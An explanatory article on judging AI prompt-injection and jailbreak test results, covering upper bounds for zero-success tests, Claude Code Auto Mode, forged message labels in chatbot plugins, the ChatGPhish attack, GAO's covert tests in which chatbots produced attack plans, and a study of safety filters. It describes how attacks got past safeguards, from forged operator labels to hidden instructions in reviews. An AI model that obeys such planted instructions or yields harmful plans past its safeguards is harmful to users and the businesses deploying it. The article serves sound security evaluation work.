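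The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the unknown success rate. If *p* were 1%, 720 failures in a row would happen less than once in 1,000 tests, so a rate that high is hard to believe. If *p* were 0.1%, the same result would happen 49% of the time, so the test can't rule out a rate of one success in every 1,000 attempts.

Statisticians conventionally draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean result 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

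*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is close to 3/*n* when *n* is more than about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who always uses the 95% upper bound will state too low a limit in at most 5% of tests. For 720 independent attempts, the bound is about 0.4%, or one success in 240.

Medical researchers have used this calculation for decades. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives it for small trials in which no patient has a particular side effect, and warns against concluding that the treatment is harmless. Drug regulators expect companies to use the 3/*n* version in the same situation, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence.

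Some AI researchers do the same. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, reports no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios with one of its safeguards, and gives an upper bound of 1.58%. (The formula above gives 1.2%, because the benchmark uses a somewhat more cautious method.)

The usual error bar is misleading when no attack succeeds. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a success rate *s* as the square root of *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of attempts. When *s* is zero, the standard error is also zero, so the result looks certain even after only three attempts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against methods of this type for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

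### Attempts or scenarios

The bound of 0.4% treats all 720 attempts as independent, but Trajectory Labs made ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. If Claude Code resists a planted instruction once, it will probably resist the same instruction in the same situation again, so a repeat attempt provides less new information than an attempt at a different scenario.

Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. He notes that repeated answers to one question are not independent draws from that population. He also found that the margin of error on one reading test tripled when he accounted for groups of related questions.

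If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the upper bound rises to about 4%. This bound applies to the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed. The success rate per attempt can't be higher than that share, so the bound also holds for that rate, however similar the ten attempts are.

The effective number of trials usually lies between the number of groups and the number of attempts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security company's research lab, Kaur (2026) estimates it by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per group and *ρ* is the correlation within a group, from 0 for unrelated attempts to 1 for identical ones. With ten attempts per scenario and a correlation of only 0.1, the 720 attempts are worth about 379, and the bound is roughly 0.8%. Kaur describes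 this use of the formula as an approximation.

A row of zeros gives no way to estimate *ρ*, since every scenario has the same outcome. Some idea of *ρ* comes from Anthropic's browser test, in which attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, or about 48 of 1,290. If the attempts had been independent, about 40 scenarios would have had at least one success. According to Anthropic, 11 did. Attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so the number of scenarios is a more prudent basis for a bound than the number of attempts.

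With Auto Mode on, no attack in the browser test succeeded against Opus 5. The table shows the bounds for both results.

| Test with no successes | What counts as one trial | Trials | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code in Auto Mode | An attempt | 720 | 0.42% |
| Claude Code in Auto Mode | A scenario | 72 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 in a browser, Auto Mode on | An attempt | 1,290 | 0.23% |
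| Claude Opus 5 in a browser, Auto Mode on | A scenario | 129 | 2.3% |

The zero behind The Decoder's hopeful headline about Opus 5 is also compatible with a product that fails in one scenario out of 50.

Claude Opus 4.8, the earlier model, failed in one of the 129 browser scenarios with Auto Mode on. This gives an upper bound of 3.6% on its failure rate, compared with 2.3% for zero failures. Nobody would have written that headline about Opus 4.8, even though the two results are statistically almost indistinguishable.

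The Opus 4.8 results provide better evidence that Auto Mode works than the Trajectory Labs test does. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 81 of the 129 scenarios, and Auto Mode reduced that to one. In the Trajectory Labs test, Claude models without these safeguards already let through only 0.09% of attacks on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a drop from two to zero shows very little about what Auto Mode added.

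### Successes that nobody counted

A result of zero may also mean that the test missed successful attacks. When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them as well as how many patients they studied.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) gives an extreme example. One automated judge flagged three of 1,040 answers to a jailbreak attack, and none was among the 48 that the study had labelled successful. The judge checked for toxic language, but most of the successful answers gave harmful instructions in polite words. If the answers had been slightly different, the judge could have reported zero successful attacks even though about one answer in 22 was harmful.

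If a judge recognises only half of all successes, every bound in the table doubles, and if it recognises none, as here, the test sets no bound. The browser test is fairly safe from this problem because a program checked whether each injection had achieved its goal. In its announcement about Claude Code, Anthropic describes the harm a successful attack would have caused but doesn't explain who or what decided whether an attack had succeeded.

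Some attempts may never have reached the model. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of AI models that carry out penetration tests, reported 91 refusals by Claude Sonnet. A later audit found that the model had never refused anything, and that all 91 were failures of the service through which the researchers reached it. In a test of resistance, testers could similarly mistake a lost connection for a blocked attack.

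A positive control guards against both problems. The tester runs the same attacks on a system known to be vulnerable and checks that they succeed and that the judge scores them as successes. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such reference systems but almost never report the results.

Trajectory Labs' test had something close to a positive control. Its attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex with full access to the computer, and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic review on. So the attacks ran and could do harm, and the judge could recognise at least some successes.

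### Attacks from outside the pool

The bounds apply only to attacks drawn from the same pool as those in the test. If the furniture shop's chatbot resists 72 instructions hidden in product reviews, that result sets an upper limit on how often similar reviews will work, but not on how often instructions hidden in a customer's photograph will. Kaur shows mathematically that however many attacks fail in a test, the success rate in actual use could still be close to 100% if real attackers favour a kind that was rare in the test.

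Real attackers also look for whatever works rather than choosing attacks at random. Nasr and colleagues did the same, and overturned near-zero results for most of the 12 defences they tested. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic, so a tester can't easily show that a set of attacks resembles real ones.

Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks on Claude Code against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so that every model in the published comparison would face them for the first time. This made the comparison fairer, but it also limited the test, because the attackers had not adapted their attacks to Opus 5 or to Auto Mode.

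Other results in Anthropic's announcement show that Auto Mode can score zero on one set of dangers and miss a noticeable share of another. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one permission request in each session contained a clearly dangerous command. Auto Mode would have blocked 89% of these commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. The safety organisation Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions, and the classifier missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Neither figure is a rate for prompt injection in normal use, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a rate for real traffic.

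Some people at Anthropic drew broader conclusions. In July, before the results came out, Cat Wu said that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's. Willison thought auto mode was better than constantly asking users for approval, but he wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that any version of it could stop one particular kind of attack.

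On 26 August, less than three weeks after the announcement, security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an attack outside the tested set succeeded against Opus 5 in Auto Mode 60% to 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. His samples were five runs each.

Rehberger says Anthropic told him that the mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the mode is a convenience feature with "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". This account is consistent with Anthropic's announcement, which said that Auto Mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommended that users review high-stakes changes themselves, but it is much harder to reconcile with Wu's remark.

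The result of zero from Trajectory Labs is still correct for the 72 scenarios tested. In an update to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), Willison accepted a reader's objection that Rehberger's attack wasn't a prompt injection in the usual sense. If the objection is right, the attack doesn't contradict a claim about prompt injection alone, though the distinction will matter little to a user who has lost data.

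The test result is also specific to Claude Code 2.1.205, the latest public version on 17 July, which Trajectory Labs used. In October, Anthropic announced that Auto Mode would become the default in most Claude apps and noted that the published data were specifically for Claude Code. The 4% bound doesn't automatically apply to those apps or to later versions of Claude Code.

### Why refuting is easier than confirming

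Rehberger's percentages deserve the same scrutiny as Anthropic's zero. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that two of Rehberger's three variants succeeded in three out of five runs and the other in four. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. Rehberger calls the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. They also measure how often an attack he had already developed succeeded, not the share of all attacks that would succeed.

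The sample is small, but it is enough to show that the attack was unlike those in the test. If the attack had succeeded only 4% of the time, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would have been less than 1 in 1,500.

A claim of immunity, such as "No attack can get past this safeguard", is false if one attack can, whether it works 15% or 95% of the time. But the success must be reproducible, since a single one could be a glitch or a judge's mistake. Rehberger's variants succeeded in 10 of 15 runs, so a glitch is unlikely.

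No number of failed attacks can confirm that a chatbot's true rate of successful attacks is zero, because the upper bound on that rate never reaches zero. Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many trials. By Kaur's figures, a tester needs 299 independent failed attacks to support a limit of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. Each limit applies only to the pool from which the attacks were drawn.

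The asymmetry largely disappears when a vendor claims a low rate of successful attacks instead of immunity. In one of Kaur's examples, a tester makes 520 attempts to find out whether the true rate is 1% or 0.5%. Zero successes would favour the lower rate by about 14 to one. A single success would still favour it by about seven to one, because a rate of 1% would normally produce about five. ShopHelper's vendor, who promised no more than five successes in 1,000 attempts, could therefore report one and keep the claim, while a vendor who had promised that hidden instructions could never trick the chatbot would have to withdraw it.

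## Whether the model or the finished product was tested

A vendor that reports one success in 1,000 attempts must also say what the testers attacked. They may have attacked a bare model, meaning the language model alone with at most a few lines of instructions. They may have attacked a configured model, which is the same model with stated settings and safeguards, usually in an environment the testers built. Or they may have attacked the product. For the furniture shop, the product is the chatbot on its website, with the shop's instructions, customer reviews, order lookup and whatever the plugin provider has added.

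Testers often prefer bare and configured models because they can send them thousands of attacks without asking a shop's permission or putting its customers at risk. But customers use only the finished product, so a buyer needs some reason to think a result for the model also applies to the product.

### What safeguards add

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 contains results for the model with and without added safeguards. In the browser test by professional attackers, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The safeguards include probes, which are small detectors that check the model's internal activity for signs of an injection.

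The table shows these results and those from two other tests. The last two columns give the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, out of ten attempts in the browser test and 200 in the other tests.

| Opus 4.8 at work | Thinking | Attempts, no safeguards | Attempts, safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Scenarios, safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In a browser | On | 31.5% | 0.5% | 62.8% | 3.9% |
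| In a browser | Off | 17.8% | 0.0% | 46.5% | 0.0% |
| Writing code | On | 7.03% | 2.09% | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| Writing code | Off | 17.44% | 4.11% | 95.0% | 65.0% |
| Operating a computer | On | 7.14% | 5.11% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Operating a computer | Off | 6.21% | 3.75% | 64.3% | 64.3% |

According to VentureBeat, the 0.5% figure applies to Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork, two of Anthropic's own products. Companies that connect their own software to the model through Anthropic's API get it without the safeguards. Anthropic says only that it uses probes by default in "most of our agentic products", so VentureBeat sensibly advises buyers to get written confirmation of which figure applies to them. If the furniture shop's plugin used Opus 4.8 through the API, its provider would be wrong to quote 0.5%. The 31.5% figure wouldn't describe the shop's chatbot either, because the chatbot doesn't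 browse the web.

Safeguards can also change which model looks best. When neither model had safeguards, Claude Mythos Preview, the more capable model, was much harder to attack than Opus 4.8, and 5.9% of browser attempts against it succeeded. With safeguards on, the rate was 2.4% for Mythos Preview and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview failed in eight scenarios and Opus 4.8 in five, a difference too small to rank them. Still, a buyer who compared only the bare models would have expected Mythos Preview to have a large advantage, which the finished products did not show.

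The benefit of safeguards depends heavily on the model's task. With thinking on, they cut attackers' success rate per attempt by a factor of 63 in the browser, about three when the model wrote code and only 1.4 when it operated a computer. On computer tasks, they made no clear difference against an attacker with 200 attempts. The attacker eventually succeeded in 50.0% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a difference of one scenario out of 14, in which a single attempt succeeded with safeguards on. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed an even wider gap between tasks. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against it failed in a coding test without safeguards, while attackers eventually succeeded in 57.1% of the computer scenarios with safeguards on.

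The effects of settings are just as hard to generalise about. Turning on thinking made Opus 4.8 more resistant to attack when it wrote code but less resistant when it used a browser. A buyer who had seen Cisco's results for Grok, where reasoning roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks, would have expected an improvement in both cases.

The 0.5% figure comes from a fairly favourable test. The attacks were developed against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic warns that they may miss weaknesses specific to the newer model. In the coding test, an automated attacker that could revise its attacks over 200 attempts succeeded in 37.5% of scenarios, even with safeguards on.

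A product's instructions can also help. Anthropic reports that safety instructions on claude.ai, its chat website, made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than the same model did through the API without instructions.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic also ran a one-week competition with the security company Gray Swan, in which attackers tried 12 scenarios against several companies' models. Claude models again took part without their product safeguards, while rival models may have had some. Opus 4.8 did better than comparable rivals, so the mismatch doesn't undermine that ranking. If it had done worse, readers couldn't have told whether the model or the missing safeguards were responsible.

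Anthropic describes these results as "a lower bound for the practical robustness of the deployed systems" built around its models. That is reasonable for its own products, where it adds protection to the model, but it may not hold for other companies' products, because a company that builds on the model can also remove protection.

### How plugins weaken a model

The model makers' main built-in defence depends on labels. Software that uses a model labels each message as coming from the operator, the user, the chatbot itself or a tool. Makers train their models to give the operator's messages the most authority and tool results the least. The plugin applies the labels, so the defence works only if those labels are accurate.

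Kaya and colleagues examined 17 chatbot plugins. Eight of them, used on about 8,000 websites, accepted the record of the conversation from the visitor's browser without checking that it was genuine. A visitor could therefore forge messages from the chatbot and, with seven of the eight, from the operator. Of the 15 plugins that could gather text from web pages, seven gave this text the operator's label, and only one gave it the low-trust label meant for tools.

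The researchers measured one effect on live products. They randomly picked 300 websites that used the most popular plugin and tried to get each site's chatbot to reveal its instructions. Asking directly worked 1% of the time. Adding a message falsely labelled as the operator's raised that to 56%, and adding one falsely attributed to the chatbot raised it to 55%. At least one of these two methods worked on 219 of the 300 sites. The harm was probably small in most cases, since about three-quarters of the instructions were minor variations on standard templates.

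To avoid attacking real businesses, the researchers tested more dangerous attacks on a simulated chatbot they built for a water bottle shop. They tried to get it to write computer code, which a sales assistant has no reason to do, and to send everyone at a company a message containing an attacker's link. The table shows how often each attack succeeded in 50 runs, ten on each of five OpenAI models.

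| The shop's instructions | Code, customer's label | Code, operator's label | Company message, customer's label | Company message, operator's label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 0 | 49 | 1 | 15 |
| Stricter | 0 | 31 | 0 | 20 |
| Stricter, and forbidding code | 0 | 12 | 1 | 30 |

Someone who tested these models with correct labels would have concluded that customers couldn't get them to write code at all. With the basic instructions and a plugin that accepted false labels, attempts to get code almost always succeeded. The attacks were simple, and the researchers weren't trying to find the best ones.

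The stricter instructions helped against one attack but apparently made the other more successful. The increase in company messages from 15 to 30 comes mostly from two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which went from almost never sending the message to always sending it. Two models are too few to show that strict instructions generally backfire. Adding rules against misuse to the instructions for the tools themselves did help, cutting success rates by 40% to 75%.

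Labels also mattered for instructions hidden in a product review. Across 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the hidden instruction worked 13% of the time when the plugin labelled the review as a tool result, and 41% of the time when the plugin appended the review to the shop's own instructions. Both figures are for the basic instructions.

The models tested were available in 2025, so newer ones may well give different rates. The simulation also used a configured model rather than a product, although the researchers copied its instructions and labelling from products they had observed. The results from the 300 live websites are better evidence of what customers encountered, but only for the least harmful of the attacks.

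A poor result for a plugin-based chatbot therefore doesn't show that its model is weak. The furniture shop might switch to a more expensive model when it only needs a plugin that labels messages correctly.

### Flaws in how an answer appears

A product can also be unsafe because of what it does with the model's answer. *ChatGPhish*, a May 2026 report by the security firm Permiso, describes how text planted in a web page could make ChatGPT include phishing links, images and false account warnings in its summary of the page. The attack required the model to follow the planted text, but it also relied on the interface, which displayed working links and loaded images without showing that they came from the web page.

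A tester who read the model's answers as plain text might have noticed a suspicious link but wouldn't have learned that users could click it. OpenAI could remove much of the danger by changing how ChatGPT displays such material, without making the model any better at ignoring planted instructions.

Permiso says OpenAI's bug-reporting programme first replied that it couldn't reproduce the problem. After a more detailed report, the programme classed the problem as not applicable, and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* inferred from this timeline that OpenAI had not yet fixed the problem. The word "duplicate" suggests that OpenAI already knew about it, but doesn't show how serious the company thought it was. Permiso sells security products, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious.

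A chatbot can have security flaws even when its model does nothing wrong. One plugin in the study by Kaya and colleagues connected each visitor's browser directly to the model's provider. This exposed the website owner's access key, which others could have used at the owner's expense. The plugin was on more than 130 websites in August 2024.

### When odd output is a vulnerability

Ross Donald of Pen Test Partners found weaknesses in the Eurostar chatbot that raise the question of which findings should count as vulnerabilities. SiliconANGLE reports that the weaknesses included the handling of earlier messages in a conversation, which an attacker could manipulate. Kaya and colleagues found much the same weakness in eight plugins.

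According to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar said the chatbot answered general enquiries and had no connection to customer accounts or internal systems. Pen Test Partners accepted that the chatbot had no access to sensitive customer data, but was concerned that the same flaws could become more serious if Eurostar later let it handle bookings or personal information.

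A reasonable way to judge a chatbot's strange output is to ask whether an attacker gains access or power that he shouldn't have, and whether this harms somebody. If a visitor gets a railway's chatbot to write a poem, he wastes a little of the railway's money. If he makes it display web code only in his own browser, he affects only himself. Revealed instructions matter if they contain a password or a confidential price list, but hardly matter if they are a standard template.

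By this test, most of what Pen Test Partners demonstrated were weaknesses rather than a serious vulnerability. ChatGPhish does count as a serious vulnerability, because a stranger who writes a web page can show someone else a phishing link. The simulated water-bottle shop also had one, because a false label let a visitor send messages to a company's employees.

However, the test can favor a vendor too much. TechRadar reports that the researchers made no attempt to reach other users' data. That was responsible, but it means their findings can't show whether the poorly checked conversation identifiers would have given them access. Eurostar was better placed to find out, and its statement that customer data was never at risk is relevant but not independent evidence.

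It was also sensible to fix the flaws before the chatbot gained more permissions. A company that adds a booking tool may not think to recheck a weakness it dismissed as harmless a year earlier. A tester can help by reporting separately what the attack achieved and what it could achieve if the chatbot had more access.

### Products that change after a test

The most popular plugin changed a lot within six months. In October 2024, its developer learned that visitors could add false messages to the conversation. By December, the developer had stopped relying on the visitor's browser for the conversation record and had tightened the standard instructions. The plugin gained support for tools in February 2025, and by April at least 144 chatbots were using them, including 42 with tools written by the websites' own developers. A test in January would have examined the plugin after the repair but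 before tools allowed it to do much damage.

The developer of the second most popular plugin was less willing to make changes, telling the researchers that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". The plugin began to log a warning when it detected a false message, but it remained vulnerable.

Changing only the model can also make a product less secure. When the simulated shop appended reviews to its basic instructions, the planted review worked in none of ten runs against Claude Sonnet 3.5 but in nine of ten against the newer Claude Sonnet 4. Kaya and colleagues think that more capable models follow instructions in that position more faithfully, including an attacker's. When the shop labelled reviews as tool results, Sonnet 4 followed the planted instruction only once.

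Anthropic's own tests show that a newer model isn't always more resistant to attack. With thinking on and no safeguards, the share of attack attempts that succeeded in the browser fell from 40.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8. When the models operated a computer, the share rose from 0.46% to 7.14%. Anthropic discloses that Opus 4.8 was less robust in several settings, but a customer whose product switches models automatically may never read the report.

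Results also depend on which version of the safeguards was tested. Anthropic tested several models in a browser against an automated attacker, without safeguards, with its original safeguards and with improved ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rates were 8.0%, 7.6% and 1.4%. The drop from 8.0% to 7.6% is small enough that it could be due to chance. For the older Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 13.8%, 10.7% and 2.0%, so Sonnet 4 with the improved safeguards did considerably better than Opus 4.5 with the original ones. A result labelled only "safeguards on" would not show which version was used.

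Some changes are almost invisible to users. Claude Code used to add text to the files it read, reminding the model to consider whether they were malicious. Anthropic removed the reminder after concluding that it no longer measurably improved security for any model. That may have been the right decision, but a tester with older results would need to know about it. Customers also change products, for example by connecting another app or switching off Lockdown Mode.

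### What a tester must record

A result stays attached to a product only if readers can tell whether they have the same product. A record for the shop's chatbot might look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Product and version | ShopHelper 4.2 on the shop's website |
| Model and settings | The model's exact version, with thinking off |
| Safeguards | Input filter version 2.1, on; no output filter |
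| Instructions | A full copy of the shop's instructions, with its date |
| Material it can read | Delivery policy, product pages, customer reviews |
| Tools and permissions | Order lookup, limited to the logged-in customer; no email |
| Display | Clickable links; images blocked |
| Dates | 14 to 25 September 2026 |

Outsiders can't establish every detail of what was tested without the vendor's help. Kaya and colleagues tried to identify the models behind live chatbots by asking them when their knowledge ended. Most answered, but many gave dates taken from the website's documents or the developer's instructions. A tester who can't learn the model's version should record it as unknown, because a later reader will otherwise assume that the version hasn't changed.

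The vendor may also update the model or a filter without changing the product's version number. A tester can look for such changes by repeating some of the original attacks every few weeks. If the success rate moves by more than chance would explain, something has probably changed. A steady rate is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the original attacks may not test a new connector.

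How long a rating should remain valid depends partly on how often the entries in such a record change. Some changes, such as a correction to the delivery policy, can wait for the next scheduled test. But if the shop gives its chatbot permission to send email, a test done before the change, however recent, does not show whether an attacker can misuse that permission.

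## What makes an evaluation independent

A vendor could complete such a record truthfully and still mislead the furniture shop, for instance by running five tests and publishing only the best. The shop therefore needs to know who controlled the test as well as what the testers attacked.

An independent evaluation is a test whose design, conduct and publication the vendor does not control. A vendor may control some of these and not others, so it helps to ask six separate questions:

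- Who chose the tester? A vendor can pick a firm that is known to be gentle.
- Who paid? A tester who hopes for more work has a reason to please the client.
- Who set the scope? A vendor can leave out its weakest feature.
- Who supplied access? A vendor can prepare a special version for the test, or refuse to take part.
- Who saw the results first? A vendor that sees them early can fix flaws before attackers read about them, but it can also press for softer wording.
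- Who could stop publication? If the vendor could, buyers will mostly see good results.

Payment attracts the most suspicion. The testing firm NSS Labs once found Internet Explorer more secure than Google's Chrome. Google objected that Microsoft had paid for the tests and that NSS hadn't used the latest version of Chrome, according to Business Insider's *$667 million startup Crowdstrike just lost an ugly public spat*. Microsoft's payment would be a reason to check the result carefully, but testing an old version of Chrome would have made the result less reliable even if nobody had paid NSS.

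The table applies four of the questions to tests from earlier sections and to a US government audit.

| Test | Who chose the testers | Who paid | Who set the scope | Who published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Trajectory Labs' test of Claude Code | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic chose the product and the type of attack, Trajectory Labs the scenarios | Anthropic |
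| The injection competition | Members of the public entered | Sponsors, including developers and governments | The organisers | The organisers |
| Cisco's study of 15 models | Cisco | Cisco | Cisco | Cisco |
| The government's covert tests of four chatbots | The audit office | Congress | The audit office, after a senator's request | The audit office |

OpenAI and Cisco each controlled everything about their own tests. Cisco had no reason to hide failures, because it was testing other companies' models, but it sells protection and so had a reason to find them. An evaluator can therefore be independent of the vendor and still have an interest in the outcome.

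A single document can also contain results with different degrees of independence. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card has sections on outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Their headings concern alignment (roughly, whether the model acts as its makers intend) and how easily its reasoning can be monitored. No heading in the chapter on jailbreaks and prompt injections names an outside evaluator. A reader who notices the institute's name could easily assume that it also checked the jailbreak and prompt injection figures.

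### The government's covert tests

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, posed as ordinary users and tried to get four chatbots to help plan attacks. The companies didn't know about the tests. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that GAO chose the four most used platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios, an attack meant to kill many people or an attack on the electrical grid.

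GAO released its report, GAO-27-108814, on 18 November 2026. The safeguards on all four platforms reacted, for example by refusing requests or removing information, but investigators got past them every time. They obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

GAO checked the information through research, site visits and expert interviews, and called the resulting plans "largely viable". IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that some answers contained errors and that GAO didn't test every instruction. GAO assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed.

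GAO was about as independent of the vendors as a tester can be. It needed no special access, and because the tests were covert, no company could prepare a safer version or watch the investigators' accounts more closely. The companies replied to the findings before publication, and GAO printed their replies, but GAO made the decision to publish itself. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of computer systems, described a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the research. But the tests did have a political sponsor, Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested them and used the results to call for legislation on the day they came out.

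GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO's tests captured one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and didn't support comparisons between platforms. Each platform faced only one scenario, so if one chatbot resisted attack longer than another, the difference may be due to the scenarios. GAO also withheld its prompts and didn't reveal which platform produced which result.

None of this matters much if the claim is that a platform's safeguards can't be beaten, since one reproducible success refutes it. But GAO's tests don't provide an attack success rate, and the 12 hours are only an upper limit on the time needed. That limit can't be compared with the UK AI Security Institute's times for finding universal jailbreaks, because the goals and the testers' skills were different.

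A chatbot's measured resistance to attack depends on what is counted, as one company's defence shows. The company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals and a third a redirection towards something less harmful, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). By that count, the attack success rate per prompt was close to zero. Walsh replied that the investigators had still got the information they wanted.

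### The companies' objections

Anthropic objected that GAO had no comparison group of people working without a chatbot. GAO therefore couldn't measure uplift, meaning how much the chatbot added to what someone could find out anyway. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. Yet according to Bot Mutiny, GAO also says the platforms combined existing information into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. That claim is hard to support because, without a comparison group, "weeks or months" is an estimate.

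Uplift matters more for judging how dangerous these chatbots are than for judging their safeguards, because a safeguard meant to block a request has failed if the answer gets through, even if the answer was also in a library.

OpenAI complained that the report didn't always distinguish what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. This is a fair criticism of headlines about chatbots planning attacks, since MeriTalk reports that the investigators assembled the plans using outside sources and their own experience as well. GAO replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack.

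Anthropic also said it couldn't verify the findings, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), although it didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system. In an October letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, the company asked for any further detail GAO could share to help it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. GAO had good reason to keep its methods from the public, but that doesn't rule out sharing them privately. GAO's *Investigative Operations* explains that in earlier covert tests of government bodies, investigators briefed the tested organisation afterwards and suggested remedies where necessary.

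SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that GAO had used paid US accounts. The company considers these less risky than free or foreign accounts and moderates them differently, so GAO's result may not apply to Grok's free accounts. However, an attacker could presumably pay for an account too.

All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. An OpenAI spokesperson said GAO had tested "an older version of ChatGPT", according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). OpenAI offered some evidence of improvement by rerunning the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives. OpenAI judged that three of the original responses had fallen short of its policies, and Astra refused the requests that had led to them.

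The result is useful, but OpenAI ran the replay and judged the answers itself, and IBTimes UK notes that nobody independently verified the assessment. The test was also static and used requests written for an older model. GAO's investigators would presumably have changed their requests if they had been talking to Astra.

A newer model isn't necessarily safer. In the system card for GPT-6.2, which followed Astra, OpenAI says it adjusted how the models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

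Covert testers also have trouble interpreting what they see. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't determine whether these were safety measures or errors, though someone inside the companies could have looked it up.

### A university study of security filters

GAO could test the four chatbots it chose because they were open to the public, but many security products aren't. In *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, Palit and Woods (2025) of the University of Edinburgh tried to test the tools that companies add to a chatbot to screen the model's inputs and outputs. They searched for such tools in August 2024 and found 13. Four were open source, so anyone could download them, and nine were proprietary.

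All 13 tools were said to defend against prompt injection, and most were said to stop jailbreaks and leaks of personal data. Only four were said to protect against attacks meant to make a chatbot unavailable. Some proprietary tools had no technical documentation, so the researchers had to work out the claimed features from press releases.

The researchers asked the makers of nine proprietary tools for trial or limited access. Only four of those tools were available on trial, and the researchers tested three of them, along with the four open-source tools. The results don't cover the other six proprietary tools. They also can't be taken as typical of the market, because the makers who allowed testing may have been the more confident ones.

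Palit and Woods used 500 prompts, 379 malicious and 121 harmless, written for four applications, including a translation assistant and a personal finance chatbot. Some attacks were handwritten, and others came from automated attack tools. The researchers first gave each detection tool the prompt alone, then added the application's instructions. For comparison, they also asked an ordinary language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to classify the prompts. The table shows the share of attacks each detection tool caught and the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flagged. LangKit has two rows because the researchers tested two of its scanners.

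| Tool | Attacks caught, prompt alone | Harmless prompts flagged, prompt alone | Attacks caught, with instructions | Harmless prompts flagged, with instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lakera Guard | 50.1% | 5.7% | 70.9% | 14.0% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36.4% | 6.6% | 48.0% | 7.4% |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 30.0% | 8.2% | 31.9% | 9.9% |
| LLM Guard | 60.4% | 12.3% | 56.2% | 36.3% |
| Vigil | 51.6% | 9.0% | 41.6% | 4.1% |
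| Rebuff | 84.0% | 68.0% | Timed out | Timed out |
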